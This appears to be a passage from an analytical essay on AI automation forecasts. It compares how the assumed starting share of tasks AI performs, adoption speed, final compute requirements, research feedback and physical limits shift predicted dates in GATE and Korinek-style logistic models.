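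A simulation that changed only the starting share would show which effect is stronger, but Epoch AI does not appear to have published one. Neither *GATE* nor the model's documentation reports one. Users of the online model can run it by varying the share within its published range of 5 to 20 percent. But Epoch AI warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best investment plan, and advises users to change a setting slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. A shift of a few months in the arrival date could easily come from such a failure.

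Such a test would also be slightly inconsistent, because Epoch AI inferred the default share from spending on computing and the elasticity of substitution. If a user changes only the share, the simulated economy no longer matches that spending. A more careful test would also change the elasticity, but that would alter growth throughout the simulation, so the user could not tell how much of the shift came from the starting share.

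GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain about future automation and learns from experience. In every future the planner considers, automation starts at the same share and rises along the same line, and only the stopping point differs. So even with this setting, the planner cannot learn from today's share whether the hardest tasks are close or far away, which made a four-year difference in the simple example.

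### Shifts on a logistic curve

Models of adoption usually have no compute requirement. Korinek and colleagues use logistic curves, on which the effect of the starting value has an exact formula. Take a share *f* with a ceiling *M* and a speed κ, which reaches half of its ceiling at the date *t*₀. Dividing the share by the distance still left to the ceiling gives its odds, and the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

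$$\ln\frac{f}{M-f}=\kappa\,(t-t_0)$$

If one modeller starts at *f*₁ and another at a lower value *f*₂, and both use the same speed, the second curve reaches every later value with a delay of

$$\Delta t=\frac{1}{\kappa}\left[\ln\frac{f_1}{M-f_1}-\ln\frac{f_2}{M-f_2}\right]$$

The delay is the change in log-odds divided by the slope.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the diffusion share rises at a speed of 0.744 a year. Halving its start from 10 to 5 percent changes the log-odds from −2.197 to −2.944, so the delay is

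$$\frac{2.944-2.197}{0.744}\approx1.0\text{ year}$$

This delay is for the diffusion share alone. The performed share also depends on the affected share, which keeps rising and offsets part of the delay. AI therefore performs 20 percent of all tasks in early December 2029 instead of late March, about 8.3 months later.

This calculation holds the speed of diffusion fixed, but Korinek and colleagues derive the speed from their value for 2030. If diffusion starts at 5 percent and must still reach 60 percent by the start of 2030, its speed rises from 0.744 to 0.957. AI then performs 20 percent of tasks in mid-May 2029, a delay of only about six weeks.

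Halving the diffusion share lowers the performed share at the start of 2030 from 30 to about 21 percent if the speed is fixed, but leaves it at 30 percent if the 2030 value is fixed. A modeller with good evidence about how fast firms adopt AI should fix the speed. Fixing the 2030 value makes more sense if that value comes from separate evidence about what AI will be able to do and how widely firms will use it. In this scenario both the speed and the 2030 value are assumptions, so neither method has much support.

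The same formulas can show the effect of the higher estimate of the performed share that worker surveys support. If AI takes part in 5 percent of task instances instead of 1.4 percent, and the diffusion share accounts for the whole difference, the diffusion share starts at about 36 percent. The next table shows when AI would perform 20 percent of all tasks in the extreme scenario.

| Diffusion share in mid-2026 | Performed share in mid-2026 | Date of 20%, same speed | Date of 20%, same value for 2030 |
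|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | December 2029 | May 2029 |
| 10% | 1.4% | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| 36% | 5% | February 2028 | October 2028 |

Replacing 1.4 percent with 5 percent brings the date forward by five to fourteen months. Five months is more believable, because at the original speed a diffusion share that starts at 36 percent would reach about 88 percent by 2030, and people would then do very few instances of the affected tasks without AI.

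### Exponential growth

When a share is small, a logistic curve is almost the same as exponential growth. If a share doubles every *D* years, the time it takes to grow from *f*₀ to a target *f*\* is

$$t=D\,\log_2\frac{f^*}{f_0}$$

Halving the starting share delays reaching any higher target by exactly one doubling time. If the performed share doubles every year, it takes about 3.8 years to grow from 1.4 to 20 percent, and two years to grow from 5 to 20 percent. If it doubles every six months, both times and the difference between them are halved.

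Estimates of the performed share from usage data range from 1.4 to 8 percent, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If the share doubles every year, a modeller who uses the lowest estimate will date every future milestone about two and a half years later than a modeller who uses the highest.

Exponential growth is a poor guide to higher milestones, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. At one doubling a year, a share of 5 percent would pass 100 percent in 4.3 years. On a logistic curve that grows equally fast at first, the share would be about 52 percent by then and still rising. The formula also assumes that modellers who disagree about the starting share agree about the doubling time. If they define AI use differently, they may well measure different growth rates too.

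### The final requirement and research feedback

Other inputs move the date of full automation much further than the starting share does. When Davidson lowers his median for the final requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date of full automation moves from 2043 to 2033. Each order of magnitude moves the date by about two years, which fits his rough estimate that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. On the trend that *GATE* uses, its whole range of final requirements spans 16 years.

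The table compares these shifts with those from the starting share. All of them bring the milestone forward.

| Change | Milestone | Sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI does 20% of tasks instead of none, same final requirement, no feedback | AI can do all tasks | 0 |
| Today's AI does 20% of tasks instead of none, same compute gap, no feedback | AI can do all tasks | 4 years |
| AI reaches 20% five years sooner, same final requirement, with feedback | AI can do all tasks | 3 years |
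| The automation curve starts at 10% instead of 5%, compute on trend | AI can do 20% of tasks | 7 months |
| The diffusion share starts at 10% instead of 5%, extreme scenario | AI performs 20% of tasks | 6 weeks to 8 months |
| The final requirement is 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | AI can do all tasks | 10 years |
| AI helps with research and production during takeoff | AI can do all tasks | 7 years |

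The four-year shift from the starting share also comes from lowering the final requirement, and the starting share only gave the modeller a reason to lower it. Keeping the compute gap fixed lowers that requirement by four orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude brings the arrival date forward by one year.

Arrival dates also depend on how well researchers can work in parallel, because adding thousands of AI researchers helps less if doubling the number of researchers produces much less than twice the progress. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Davidson's default penalty for parallel work is too small, and finds that a larger one moves the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. That delay is longer than any the table shows for an error in the starting share.

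If AI already does a larger share of AI research, the arrival date could be either earlier or later. Today's pace of progress already includes AI's help, so a higher share today means that further automation can speed up research less. By the rule METR uses, going from 25 to 80 percent of research labour makes that labour 3.75 times as productive, while going from 40 to 80 percent makes it only three times as productive. But AI that already does 40 percent is also closer to 80 percent, which could bring the date forward.

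Physical limits could outweigh all of these inputs. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who find that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The model does not include this limit. By default, algorithms in the model can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, and extra running compute can add the equivalent of 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. If training stopped growing at 10²⁸ FLOP, effective compute would peak at about 10³⁴·⁵, a hundredth of what full automation requires, so AI would never do all tasks, whatever its share was in 2025. A limit of 10³¹ FLOP would allow just enough effective compute for full automation.

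Adoption dates depend far more on speed than on the starting share. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start with AI performing 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026, but AI reaches 20 percent about two years later in the substantial scenario than in the extreme one, and about eight years later in the modest one. With the extreme scenario's speeds unchanged, a two-year delay would require a starting share of about 0.09 percent, a fifteenth of the assumed figure. An eight-year delay would require a share about a hundred thousand times smaller than 1.4 percent.
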